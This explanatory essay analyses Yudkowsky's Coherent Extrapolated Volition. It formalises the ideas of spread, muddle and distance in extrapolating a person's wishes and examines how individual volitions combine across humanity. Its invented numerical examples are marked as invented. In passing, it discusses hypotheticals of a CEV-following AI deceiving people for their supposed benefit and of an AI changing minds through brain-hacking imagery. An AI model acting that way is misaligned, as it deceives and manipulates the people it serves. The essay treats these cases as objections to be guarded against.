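# Measuring the Spread and Instability of Extrapolated Volition

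## What extrapolated volition is and where its variation comes from

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after a specified idealization, such as learning more facts or reflecting for longer. Henry Sidgwick considered an early version in 1874, the view that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to them. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton each developed a version between 1971 and 1986. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Luke Muehlhauser and a user called crazy88, traces this history. It notes that philosophers in this tradition typically wanted to define what is good for someone, whereas an engineer might want only a method that finds it out reasonably well.

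The use of extrapolated volition in engineering began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want under idealization and act on that, rather than obey requests literally or follow a short list of moral principles from its programmers. Nobody has yet extrapolated a real person's volition, so claims about how much the results would vary rest on argument, experiments on related questions and invented examples.

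### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's running example, Fred wants a diamond that is in exactly one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the person helping him knows the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why giving Fred box A would not really help him. Fred would be happier opening B, and he would predictably regret A but not B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

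All four point to the same box, so nobody has to choose between them here, but they can conflict in other cases. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky imagined a version of himself who was addicted to heroin and thought it an excellent idea. Going by later satisfaction would seem to favour supplying the drug. Yudkowsky did not want the addict's craving to count as a reason to supply it, and preferred to let his current values judge that possible future. "What Fred would want" therefore has to be specified even when Fred is the only person involved.

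In the harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and he must decide what the code of a Friendly AI, one that is good for humanity, should look like. He has to learn whole disciplines rather than one missing fact, acquire new skills, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Even a successful crash course would take years.

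Yudkowsky expected that Freds in different Everett branches, the diverging histories of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, would not write identical code and would probably write different AIs. Today's Fred might not recognize any of these later selves, but some of his present wishes already apply to the AIs they might write. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI that tiled the solar system with paperclips.

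The AI starts with a readout of the present Fred's brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, adds its own knowledge, does "something complicated" and produces a construal of his volition. Yudkowsky called the complicated part the "dynamic"; "extrapolation procedure" is a plainer name. Giving a process that name doesn't guarantee that its output reflects Fred's volition. As Yudkowsky pointed out, one could give the name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

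### The 2004 formula

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions share. He defined CEV, in terms he called poetic, as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished ..." and had "grown up farther together".

The example of the two boxes illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster addresses mistakes of reasoning. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking better as well as faster.

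Extrapolating us as "more the people we wished we were" is a larger step, because it changes our motives. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but an inspection of Fred's mind shows that the real cause is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred were extrapolated with less hatred, he would reject the plan in horror, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

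Yudkowsky included the phrase "grown up farther together" because people form their views around other people. He wanted the procedure to model human interaction, including the social forces that make people kinder, rather than extrapolate the person one would become alone in a padded cell. The procedure might still leave out some influences as not worth extrapolating.

The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results. It should act where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes reinforce one another, and leave options open where humanity's future course is unpredictable. The AI has to look for convergence and may not find it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a precursor of its programme, declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

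The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means settling whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what that volition favours. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three directions of extrapolation for an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It omits growing up together, which the earlier statement included. It also says that terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden, and that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. An implementer would therefore get different instructions from the two statements, and would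 have to make choices that neither settles.

### One notation for a run

The 2004 text contains no equation, but its ingredients fit into one:

V = E(s, t, e, w)

Here V is the outcome, the extrapolated volition, and E is the extrapolation procedure. The four inputs are:

- s, the person's starting state: Fred as he is now, with his beliefs, desires and habits of thought
- t, the idealization settings: what he learns, in what order, how long he reflects, which motives change
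- e, the simulated environment: his surroundings, companions and institutions while he reflects
- w, chance: everything random that happens along the way

A run is one execution of E with all four inputs held fixed. In the diamond example, s is a Fred who wants the diamond and believes it is in box A, t supplies its true location, and V is box B. The environment and chance hardly matter in this example, but any of the four inputs might matter for the Friendly AI.

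**Chance.** Yudkowsky doubted that any amount of computing power could simulate a person perfectly, because quantum events would make the simulation and the person diverge. The AI should therefore extrapolate a range of possibilities, and there may be no definite answer even in principle. LessWrong's *Normative extrapolated volition* instead identifies what is right for a given person at a given moment with the fixed result of extrapolating that person, which we can only be uncertain about. The two views are compatible if that fixed result is the whole distribution of V over w. Otherwise, we need a reason to treat the result of one draw of w as the answer.

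Random numbers in the AI's program also belong under w. Yudkowsky joked about rolling thirteen dice to set them and calling these the dice that determined the fate of the human species.

**Settings.** Changing t is different because somebody chooses it. Yudkowsky was willing to let a procedure try more than one plausible definition of "want", and suggested varying how far to extrapolate and which of two orders of evaluation to use. If neither order worked, the procedure should fail. He did not claim to know whether different satisfactory starting definitions would settle into different self-consistent results or all reach essentially the same one.

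Variation from chance should be reported separately from variation between settings, as an invented example shows. Suppose the educated Fred must say whether an AI should offer advice that nobody asked for. In 100 runs that differ only in w, 70 Freds say yes. In another 100 runs, Fred learns history before physics instead of after, and 20 say yes. The 70–30 split in the first set comes from chance. The drop from 70 to 20 is mostly between-setting variation, since chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Pooling the 200 runs would show 45 per cent in favour and hide how much the answer depended on the order of lessons.

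**Environment.** *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* separates the question of what kind of model captures the part of a person worth amplifying from the question of what kind of environment is enough for the growth to happen. This is the division between s and e. The environment is hard to ignore when writing an exact definition. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) offered what was, as far as Christiano knew, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though Christiano doubted that it was an adequate solution to controlling AI. One way to get such precision is to place an emulated person in a hypothetical setting with powerful resources and adopt whatever values the person eventually settles on, which requires deciding what the setting contains.

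If people grow up together, e is also not independent of the other inputs. Fred's companions are being extrapolated too, so changing the other inputs changes them as well. To vary t alone, an experimenter has to hold the companions fixed artificially, which is itself a choice of environment.

**Starting state.** People change, so there is more than one s to choose from. The philosopher David Sobel used this as an objection to ideal-advisor theories. Fred's idealized self as of today may give different advice from his idealized self as of next year, and picking one of them looks arbitrary. Muehlhauser and crazy88 considered a reply based on Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model. The AI would simulate many versions of one person, from various starting times and along different developmental paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade. The drawback for measurement is that a split vote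 alone would not show which input caused it, because different starting times vary s while different paths may vary t, e or w.

Evidence about real people bears on the choice of s, though it concerns their present preferences, not extrapolated ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined moral preferences that shifted over time. Some shifts may come from people learning what they think as they make decisions, in which case their later answers should count for more. Other shifts may deserve to be ignored. Even with repeated choices from the same person, it was hard to tell why an individual's preferences had shifted, because the data didn't include the reasons. An AI that measured Fred on Tuesday would face this problem before it extrapolated anything.

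A subtler worry is instability, where a small change in the input causes a large change in V. For example, Fred's states before and after a bad night's sleep are nearly identical, but they might lead to very different outcomes. Different conclusions from two quite different versions of Fred are not evidence of instability.

**Errors in the model.** The AI has only an estimate ŝ of s, so at best it computes E(ŝ, t, e, w). In his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky described the basic plan as building an accurate model of how a person decides, then altering it in specified ways. Suppose someone is about to drink from a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model predicts that they will drink. If the AI replaces the person's beliefs with its own and keeps their values, the model predicts that they would choose water. This works only if the AI can tell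 which parts of the model are beliefs and which are values, and Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be highly messy. For instance, people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, and experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular. Even if the model reproduced this pattern accurately, the AI would still have to work out what the person values.

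Ethics also restricts how accurate the extrapolation can be, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of Fred might itself be a person. Yudkowsky thought that avoiding such simulations could limit how well the AI predicts individuals and introduce systematic biases. Such a bias might push every run in the same direction, so it might not show up as disagreement between runs.

### People, values and actions

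Everything so far concerns one person. Extrapolated volitions can also differ between people, and pooled results can make the two kinds of variation look the same. If every run for Fred ends in yes and every run for his neighbour ends in no, half of all runs end in yes. The same happens if each person's runs split evenly. In the first case the two people have settled, opposed volitions, while in the second neither has a settled volition on the question and there may be no disagreement to resolve. *Preferences*, Vallinder's outline of a dissertation on these theories, treats finding out a person's preferences, extrapolating them and aggregating them across a group as three separate problems.

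Yudkowsky gave a hypothetical example that separates model error from disagreement. An AI using an approximate extrapolation might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity agreeing with some proposition. The four-point range reflects the AI's uncertainty about its approximation. Even without that uncertainty, about a fifth of humanity would still not agree.

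Values can also vary while the recommended action stays the same, and the action can vary while values stay the same. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be after idealized reflection. The AI then seeks the action with the highest expected utility. On this definition, V is the judgement, and the action depends on V, the AI's forecasts and the available options. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) gives a simple case in which two people each want at least one apple. Their wants don't conflict when there are two apples but may well conflict when there is only one, although neither person's values have changed.

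The opposite case is Arbital's example of a population that shares no view about the best pizza topping but does not want a superintelligence to turn everyone into paperclips. The AI should prevent that outcome and leave the choice of toppings alone. Runs of the extrapolation can produce different views on toppings and much else, and still all produce the objection to being turned into paperclips.

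A fixed rule can also keep an AI's actions the same when runs of the extrapolation differ. *Position* (2026) objects that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, and proposes a floor of honesty and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish can override. With that floor, the AI would not deceive people even if the runs differed on whether deception is ever kind. Deciding how much variation should stop an AI from acting therefore requires knowing how much the runs differ on the action in question, as well as in values.

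## Spread, muddle and distance in the 2004 proposal

To compare runs, an AI needs quantities it can report, and Yudkowsky named three in the 2004 text. Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated volition is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how far it is from anything the present person would recognize. He explained them in ordinary English, mostly with examples about bananas, and gave no formulas.

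### The definitions

A volition has **spread** when several outcomes are possible and probable. Yudkowsky's example is whether you will want a banana tomorrow. There is no spread if you will predictably want one or predictably not want one, but there is if you predictably have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one. The chance may depend on quantum randomness, on facts that are fixed but unknown, or on a calculation too long for anyone to finish.

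**Muddle.** Yudkowsky used "muddle" to mean self-contradiction. For example, you would not want a banana tomorrow if you got one, but if you didn't, you would complain indignantly that you had wanted it. In a muddled version of the two-box example, Fred insists on box A and refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. A muddled person can still be predictable, since an AI might know for certain that Fred will complain whatever it does.

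**Distance.** This covers both how hard it would be to explain a volition to the present person and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. Yudkowsky graded it outward from "ground zero", the person's actual decision:

- Short distance: the person would readily agree if someone explained the volition.
- Medium distance: the person would need extended education and argument, after which the volition would seem massively obvious.
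- Long distance: the person finds the volition blankly incomprehensible.

Fred's request for box A is at zero distance, and his volition for box B is a short distance away. An extrapolation that leaves out his decision to kill Steve, whom he hates, is medium-distance by Yudkowsky's grading. Yudkowsky's long-distance example, which also has spread, imagines remote future selves with an 80 per cent probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for no reason anyone today could comprehend.

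A volition can be shocking without being distant. Yudkowsky imagined showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000, where interracial marriage would have appalled even most abolitionists. They would have understood what they saw, so the distance was not long in his sense. It was medium if enough education and argument would have persuaded them. None of his grades of distance fits a volition that the present person understands at once and would still reject after any amount of argument.

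Yudkowsky thought people helping each other should normally stay at short distance, because humans are unreliable at extrapolating their friends and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that. Society recognizes an exception for parents and children. An AI following CEV would have to work at a greater distance, because present-day Fred could not begin to specify the code of a Friendly AI.

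### What became of the three terms

Yudkowsky called the quantities "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with "more elegant first principles" once he had worked out more of the theory. His later accounts of CEV contain no such replacement.

Yudkowsky's *Re: Collective Volition* (2004), an email he sent to the SL4 mailing list a few weeks after the essay, starts from the fact that humans do not maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. A utility function can summarize a set of decisions if they obey certain consistency axioms, and human decisions often don't. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, and to treat what humankind would want as a special case. This requires a way to abstract something like a utility function from an inconsistent decision process. He wrote that he was not sure how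 to define this formally, though a formal definition might have given him a principled account of muddle.

About eight years later, in his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he described handling many possible versions of a person as "a to-do in CEV since day one". He thought Bostrom's parliament of such versions was the best model yet offered. He also expected the procedure to convert inconsistent preferences into a coherent utility function "somehow". A parliament can reach a decision despite spread, and such a conversion would remove muddle, but neither would measure how much spread or muddle there had been.

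The Arbital page on CEV as an alignment target doesn't use spread, muddle or distance as measures. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, like LessWrong's version of the theory, holds that extrapolating a person has one fixed result. Variation between estimates then looks like ignorance of that result, whereas spread as Yudkowsky defined it in 2004 can exist even when there is no single result.

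### Spread in numbers

The formulas from here on apply standard mathematics to Yudkowsky's definitions in the simplest way available. He did not write them, and the numbers for Fred are made up.

Let p be the probability that Fred will want a banana. The entropy of the outcome is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is how much information, in bits, someone lacks before learning what Fred wants. It is 0 if the answer is certain and 1 if the chances are even. For a 30 per cent chance it is 0.88.

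The other measure is the expected difference between two runs. If a run counts as 1 when Fred wants the banana and 0 when he doesn't, this is just the probability that two independent runs disagree:

D = 2p(1 − p)

For a 30 per cent chance it is 0.42, and it never exceeds 0.5.

The two measures give different results when outcomes differ by degrees. Suppose half of Fred's runs end with him wanting to give away 10 per cent of his food and half with 11 per cent. Alternatively, suppose half end with 0 per cent and half with 100. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but the expected difference is half a percentage point in the first and 50 points in the second. The expected difference is much more useful here, but it requires a scale for comparing outcomes, which exists for percentages of food but not for a choice between two ways of life.

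Spread can remain even when an AI knows that the chance of Fred wanting the banana is exactly 30 per cent. The AI may know everything that anyone could know in advance and still be unable to predict whether Fred will want it. If the chance comes from quantum events, studying Fred further won't help. In that case the spread is a property of Fred's volition, not a result of the AI's ignorance.

Yudkowsky's definition of spread also covers ignorance, so two AIs can report the same 30 per cent probability that Fred likes bananas for different reasons. One knows that a quantum event will determine whether he likes them. The other knows that Fred has a firm taste one way or the other, but is only 30 per cent confident that he likes them. Both report an entropy of 0.88 bits, but only the second AI could reduce this to zero by examining Fred.

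Mixed cases are probably more typical. Suppose the AI thinks Fred's chance is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 50 per cent. The average is 30 per cent, so the total entropy is again 0.88 bits. If the AI found out which chance was correct, the entropy would be either 0.47 bits or 1 bit, for an average of 0.73. Research could therefore remove about 0.15 bits of the original figure, which came from ignorance, and the other 0.73 would remain. An AI could report both parts. More detail about Fred would not necessarily help, since Yudkowsky suspected that most of the fine details of individual minds might add to the spread.

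Both measures also depend on which runs are counted. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) supposed that minds growing in knowledge fall into a small number of attractors, or stable end states, and that a person's environment can determine which one they reach. Goertzel didn't claim to know that either supposition was true. He asked whether one should then choose the attractor that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible environments, and was not at all comfortable with doing so.

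The averaging is also a problem for measurement. Suppose Fred always becomes a hermit if he reflects in a forest and always becomes a trader if he reflects in a town. There is no spread within either environment, but the pooled entropy is 1 bit if half the runs take place in each, and 0.47 bits if there are nine forest runs for every town run. Fred is the same in both calculations. If somebody chose the environments, the pooled figure measures variation between them, and calling it Fred's spread would be misleading.

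### The wish to be a better person

CEV extrapolates people as "more the people we wished we were", and Yudkowsky pointed out that this can raise or lower spread. In his example, you can't decide whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would reliably choose Australia. If the two cities are equally likely at first, the extrapolation reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero.

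It also adds distance. Explaining Detroit to the present you would be easy, because you were already considering it. To explain Australia, the AI would have to describe the nicer person you hope to become and then say why that person would emigrate. Yudkowsky didn't give a reason. He thought the wish to be better, taken far enough, might lead to a being too powerful and alien for the present you to understand. Predictions about such a being could in principle have very little spread and still be at long distance.

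Spread rises when people are uncertain about what kind of person to become. Yudkowsky thought that uncertainty over one such fundamental decision could affect hundreds or millions of others. For example, suppose Fred is equally likely to want to become a healer or a warrior, and the choice fixes his answers to 1,000 later questions. Each answer alone has an entropy of 1 bit, so the separate entropies add up to 1,000 bits. The joint entropy is only 1 bit, because Fred's choice determines every answer. Two runs would differ on an average of 500 answers, and the average would be the same if Fred settled each question by a separate coin toss. The joint entropy can therefore distinguish a person with one big open question from a person with a thousand small ones, but the expected difference between runs can't.

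Stuart Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014) gives a reason to expect the clause about the people we wished we were to produce divergence more often than convergence. It argues that "far mode" thinking, the kind people do about remote and abstract matters, would dominate this clause, and that such thinking diverges widely. The argument is about differences between people, but it would also apply to spread within one person if Fred's picture of his ideal self is loose enough that he might name a different ideal depending on when someone asked. Yudkowsky's example, a joke about Australia, shows that convergence is possible but is not evidence of how often to expect it.

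### Muddle in numbers

Let a be the probability that Fred objects if he gets the banana, and b the probability that he objects if he doesn't. A simple measure of muddle is the smaller of the two:

M = min(a, b)

M is the chance of a complaint when the AI picks the option less likely to cause one. In Yudkowsky's example, a and b are both 1, so M is 1. If Fred simply dislikes bananas, a is 1 and b is 0, so M is 0.

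The formula gives the wrong result if applied to pooled runs. The Fred with a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana objects to getting one in 70 per cent of runs and to going without in 30 per cent, which gives M = 0.3. But he isn't muddled in any run, because he either wants the banana or doesn't, and the AI could satisfy him in both cases. To avoid this error, the AI should ask the same Fred both questions within each run, take the smaller value, and then average across runs. The first Fred then scores 0, and the Fred who complains either way still scores 1.

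*A Model of Multi-Agent Consensus for Vague and Uncertain Beliefs* (2016) provides a precedent for measuring two such quantities separately. In its model, each proposition can be true, false or borderline. Vagueness is the average probability of "borderline", and uncertainty is the average entropy over all three values. Someone who is sure that every proposition is borderline has the maximum vagueness of 1 and zero entropy, while someone split evenly between true and false has zero vagueness and an entropy of 1 bit per proposition. The example shows that entropy alone can miss a defect that is certain to be present. This vagueness measure would not work for muddle, though, because being borderline is different from being contradictory.

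M also leaves out how strongly Fred objects. A grumble counts for as much as lasting grief.

A less obvious problem is when to count objections. Suppose the muddled Fred who insists on box A would protest if the AI handed him box B. When the AI hands over a box, he objects only to B, so M is 0. After he opens the box, he objects to the empty A but presumably not to the diamond in B, so M is 0 again. M is 1, as Yudkowsky's description requires, only if objections made at any time count. But the same rule would also give an M of 1 for a child who protests before a vaccination and would later regret having missed it. Many people would call that a lack of foresight rather than a contradiction.

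With more than two options, M can be 0 even when a person's preferences contradict each other. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Offered any two toppings, this person has a clear favourite, so M is 0 for every pair. Offered all three, they may prefer another slice to whichever one they get. Experiments in behavioural economics have produced circular preferences like this by choosing items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

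Arbital suggests several ways to help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. One could give them whatever they would pick from all three at once, give them the topping they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned. A more ambitious option is to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If that answer varies wildly with how one explains the circularity, Arbital recommends going back to one of the simpler options. In that case the explanation would have replaced the muddle with between-setting variation, because the answer would depend on how the explanation was worded.

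### Distance in numbers

An explanation of a volition can be written as a chain of n steps. Let r₁ be the probability that the first step is sound, r₂ the probability that the second is sound given the first, and so on. The probability that the whole chain holds is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A distant volition is one with a large n, a small R, or both. For the diamond there is one step, the fact that it is in box B, and R might be 0.99. Leaving Steve's murder out of Fred's volition takes about four:

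1. Hatred is Fred's real motive, and his talk of protecting other people is a rationalization.
2. Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing.
3. His wish to stop hating will survive the loss of the myth it came with, in which people grow into celestial beings of pure energy.
4. With less hatred, he would repudiate the plan.

If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, R is 0.81. Fred's views on the code of a Friendly AI might take 500 steps, and even if each had a 99 per cent chance of being sound, R would be below 0.01.

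Yudkowsky suggested that extrapolation might proceed in rounds. The AI would ask what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then ask the wiser Fred the same question, "keeping track of the increasing distance". Each round adds steps, so n rises and R can only stay the same or fall. Goertzel suggested instead that real people study the result of one extrapolation before a machine extrapolates them again. They would then cover part of the distance themselves and could object along the way.

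The number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the explanation. R is less sensitive to this, since splitting a step with reliability 0.98 into two of 0.99 hardly changes the product. A more serious fault is that R is valid only if every step is necessary. Yudkowsky gave four reasons for thinking that Fred's volition was box B. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being sound, and any one were enough, the conclusion would have a better than 99 per cent chance of being supported. Multiplying the four as steps in a chain would give 41 per cent.

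### High on one and low on the others

Three invented cases show that the quantities can vary separately. Each involves 100 runs.

In the first case, Fred has to choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City. In 50 runs he ends up wanting Detroit, and in the other 50 he ends up wanting Salt Lake City. Each of these Freds would be content with his own choice and sorry to get the other, and present-day Fred would immediately understand either answer.

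In the second case, Fred's friends are considering a surprise party. In all 100 runs, he would be annoyed if they held one, because he hates fuss, and hurt if they didn't. If his friends told him this today, he would laugh and admit it.

In the third case, the question is whether an AI should be able to change its own goals when it rewrites its code. In all 100 runs, an educated Fred says no, and he would have no complaint if the AI followed his answer. But the hunter-gatherer Fred has never heard of code, and the explanation takes 200 steps, each with a reliability of 0.99.

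| Question | Entropy | Expected difference | Muddle | Steps | Chance that all steps hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city? | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Surprise party? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Changeable goals? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.13 |

All 100 runs agree on the answer, although the chain supporting it has only a 13 per cent chance of being sound throughout. They all use the same chain, so a mistake in it would appear in every run.

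An AI would need to respond differently in each case. It could leave the choice of city open until Fred makes up his mind. Waiting would not help with the party, because Fred's reactions are already settled. For the question about goals, it should check the steps or teach Fred more rather than run the extrapolation another 100 times.

### Comprehensible or reliable?

The last case scores badly on both parts of distance, but either problem can occur without the other. A computer-checked proof with 10,000 steps might take Fred decades to follow and still be almost certainly correct. An AI might guess, with only a 30 per cent chance of being right, that Fred would want to lead his village if he knew how much his neighbours respected him, and Fred would readily agree. Yudkowsky's definition mentions firm steps, but all three of his grades depend on whether the present person would understand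 and agree, so the proof counts as long-distance and the flattering guess as short-distance.

His example of Fred and Steve shows the same thing. If people routinely modified their own minds, he wrote, we would probably regard Fred's change of heart as a short-distance extrapolation. The explanation would have the same four steps, and they might be no more reliable, but people would be more used to the idea.

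A clever enough AI could also produce agreement. Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that "merely change our minds", and gives the example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the viewer's brain. An AI might be 99 per cent sure that the spirals would change Fred's mind, but that should not count as a step with 0.99 reliability. A step is sound only if Fred would make it and accept it as a legitimate way to change his mind. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, praised the 2004 theory for no longer relying on undefined terms such as "valid", as its predecessor had. But "firm steps" needs a definition for much the same reason that "valid" did.

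Some steps are easier to test than others. Knowing more and thinking faster require accuracy and competence, which *Position* notes people can check against the outside world today, unlike the output of CEV. Anyone can open box B, but nobody can check whether a Fred with less hatred would spare Steve, because no such Fred exists. The reliabilities in the chain about Steve would therefore be the AI's own estimates, with no track record to support them.

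An AI should report how long an explanation would take separately from how likely it is to be right. Yudkowsky came close to this distinction when he wrote that he could imagine turning the world over to a long-distance volition he found incomprehensible, but would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. A person who can't follow a 10,000-step proof may still understand why the program that checked it can be trusted. Nobody has built a comparable check for steps that change what a person values.

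## From one person's spread to agreement across humanity

CEV would act for humanity, so an AI would have to combine billions of volitions, each with some spread and muddle. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look for coherence, which he defined as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement to counter it. These volitions must be free of spread and muddle on the matter in question, but not on other matters, so Fred can be torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City and still contribute to agreement about paperclips.

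### How strong minorities can outweigh majorities

Coherence rises as more people actively agree with a wish, and as they support it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

This is not majority voting. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but a simple one shows how this could work. Rate the strength of each preference from 0 to 10 and multiply it by 1 − M, where M is the person's muddle. Suppose the 60 per cent have a strength of 2 and a muddle of 0.5, the 10 per cent have a strength of 9 and no muddle, and everyone else is indifferent. For every 100 people:

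- Support: 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60
- Opposition: 10 × 9 × 1 = 90

Each opponent counts for as much as nine supporters, and any ratio above six would have been enough. If opposition counts double, to make coherence easier to counter, any ratio above three is enough.

An AI should report the totals for and against, not just the difference between them. The difference is zero if nobody cares, but also if half of humanity is passionately in favour and half passionately against. The formula also needs a common scale of strength, which the 2004 text doesn't provide. If Fred is passionate about everything and his neighbour is calm about everything, it is unclear whether Fred's wishes should count for more.

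Arbital gives a case where counting how strongly people care seems to help. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This protection fails if the majority cares enough. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which 90 per cent of people, even after a reasonable extrapolation, would get so much out of ruling over artificial people that the other 10 per cent could not outweigh them.

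Bargaining can also give a small group far too much power. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's original parliament, in which delegates negotiate knowing that one of them, chosen at random, will become dictator if they fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, any other dictator would create a heaven worth 1, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The expected value of failed negotiations to an ordinary person is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so ordinary people would do better to give the 1 per cent everything in return for not being harmed.

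Yudkowsky had doubts about his rules for coherence before he published them. In a passage he added to the 2004 text, he treats them as possible rules for a pleasant society, which might or might not belong in the AI's initial procedure. He worried that requiring too much agreement would make it hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

### Is humanity easier to predict than Fred?

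Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might predict some coherent volitions of a planet much more reliably than those of one individual. In his example, the AI is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree.

The suggestion is correct if people vary independently. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and nobody's answer has any bearing on anyone else's. The standard deviation of the share who agree, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / N) for N people:

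| Number of people | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points |
| 100 | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points |
| 8 billion | 0.0004 points |

An AI that knew nothing about Fred beyond his 80 per cent chance could still predict the world total, almost certainly to within 100,000 people.

Yudkowsky's interval is much easier to meet than that. Under a normal approximation, a 99 per cent interval extends about 2.58 standard deviations either side of the average, so the range from 78 to 82 allows a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If people varied independently, only 2,700 of them would be needed to get a standard deviation that small.

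But people may not vary independently. Suppose that early in the extrapolation society either takes up a new philosophy or doesn't, with equal chance. If it does, each person has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with the proposition; if it doesn't, the chance is 70 per cent. Fred's overall chance is still 80 per cent, so his own spread is unchanged. But the share of humanity that agrees is now almost exactly 70 per cent or almost exactly 90 per cent. Its standard deviation is 10 points, and a larger population can't reduce it further.

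The general formula for the variance of the share, the square of its standard deviation, is

p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

Here p is each person's chance of agreeing and ρ is the correlation between any two people's answers across runs. As N grows, the part due to independent variation disappears and the part due to correlation remains. The fork in the example gives a ρ of only 0.0625, but Yudkowsky's interval requires ρ below about 0.0004.

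Correlations this small are hard to see in individuals. Any two people agree in 70 per cent of runs with the fork and in 68 per cent without it. To find the fork, an AI would have to extrapolate the whole society many times and compare the totals. An error in its general model of human nature would distort the forecast in a similar way, because it would shift the prediction for everyone at once.

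CEV extrapolates people who have "grown up farther together", which gives shared forks more chance to affect the outcome. If humanity were divided into equal-sized communities, each with its own independent fork like the one above, it would take about 170 communities to reduce the standard deviation to 0.8 points. Growing up together could merge those communities into a few, or even one, and the standard deviation would then be higher.

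Influence doesn't always make a society less predictable, though. Suppose people start each run with independent views about what percentage of a harvest to share, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and talk until they all hold the same weighted average. If 8 billion views count equally, the result has a standard deviation of about 0.0002 points across runs. This rises to 2 points if only the views of 100 admired people count, and to 20 if everyone follows one prophet. In all three cases, people within a run agree completely, so their agreement doesn't show whether another run would reach the same result.

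What people learn from each other matters too. In every run, everyone who looks into box B will find the diamond. But a society that agrees to drive on the left might have agreed to drive on the right if a few early drivers had behaved differently. It isn't obvious whether moral views are more like the diamond or the driving rule, though experiments on social influence have some bearing on this.

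Yudkowsky wrote that some of humanity's possible futures may hinge on decisions it has not yet made, and that enough spread would rule out CEV as a solution. He suggested only that "some coherent volitions" would be predictable, and hoped these would be enough for "emergency first aid" to civilization. He guessed that the more obvious the need, the more likely people's medium-distance volitions were to converge.

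An AI may not need a narrow forecast of agreement to take emergency measures. If it needs two-thirds of humanity to agree before it prevents a disaster, 70 per cent and 90 per cent are both enough. But a forecast split between 40 and 90 per cent would be a serious problem, because only the higher figure meets the threshold.

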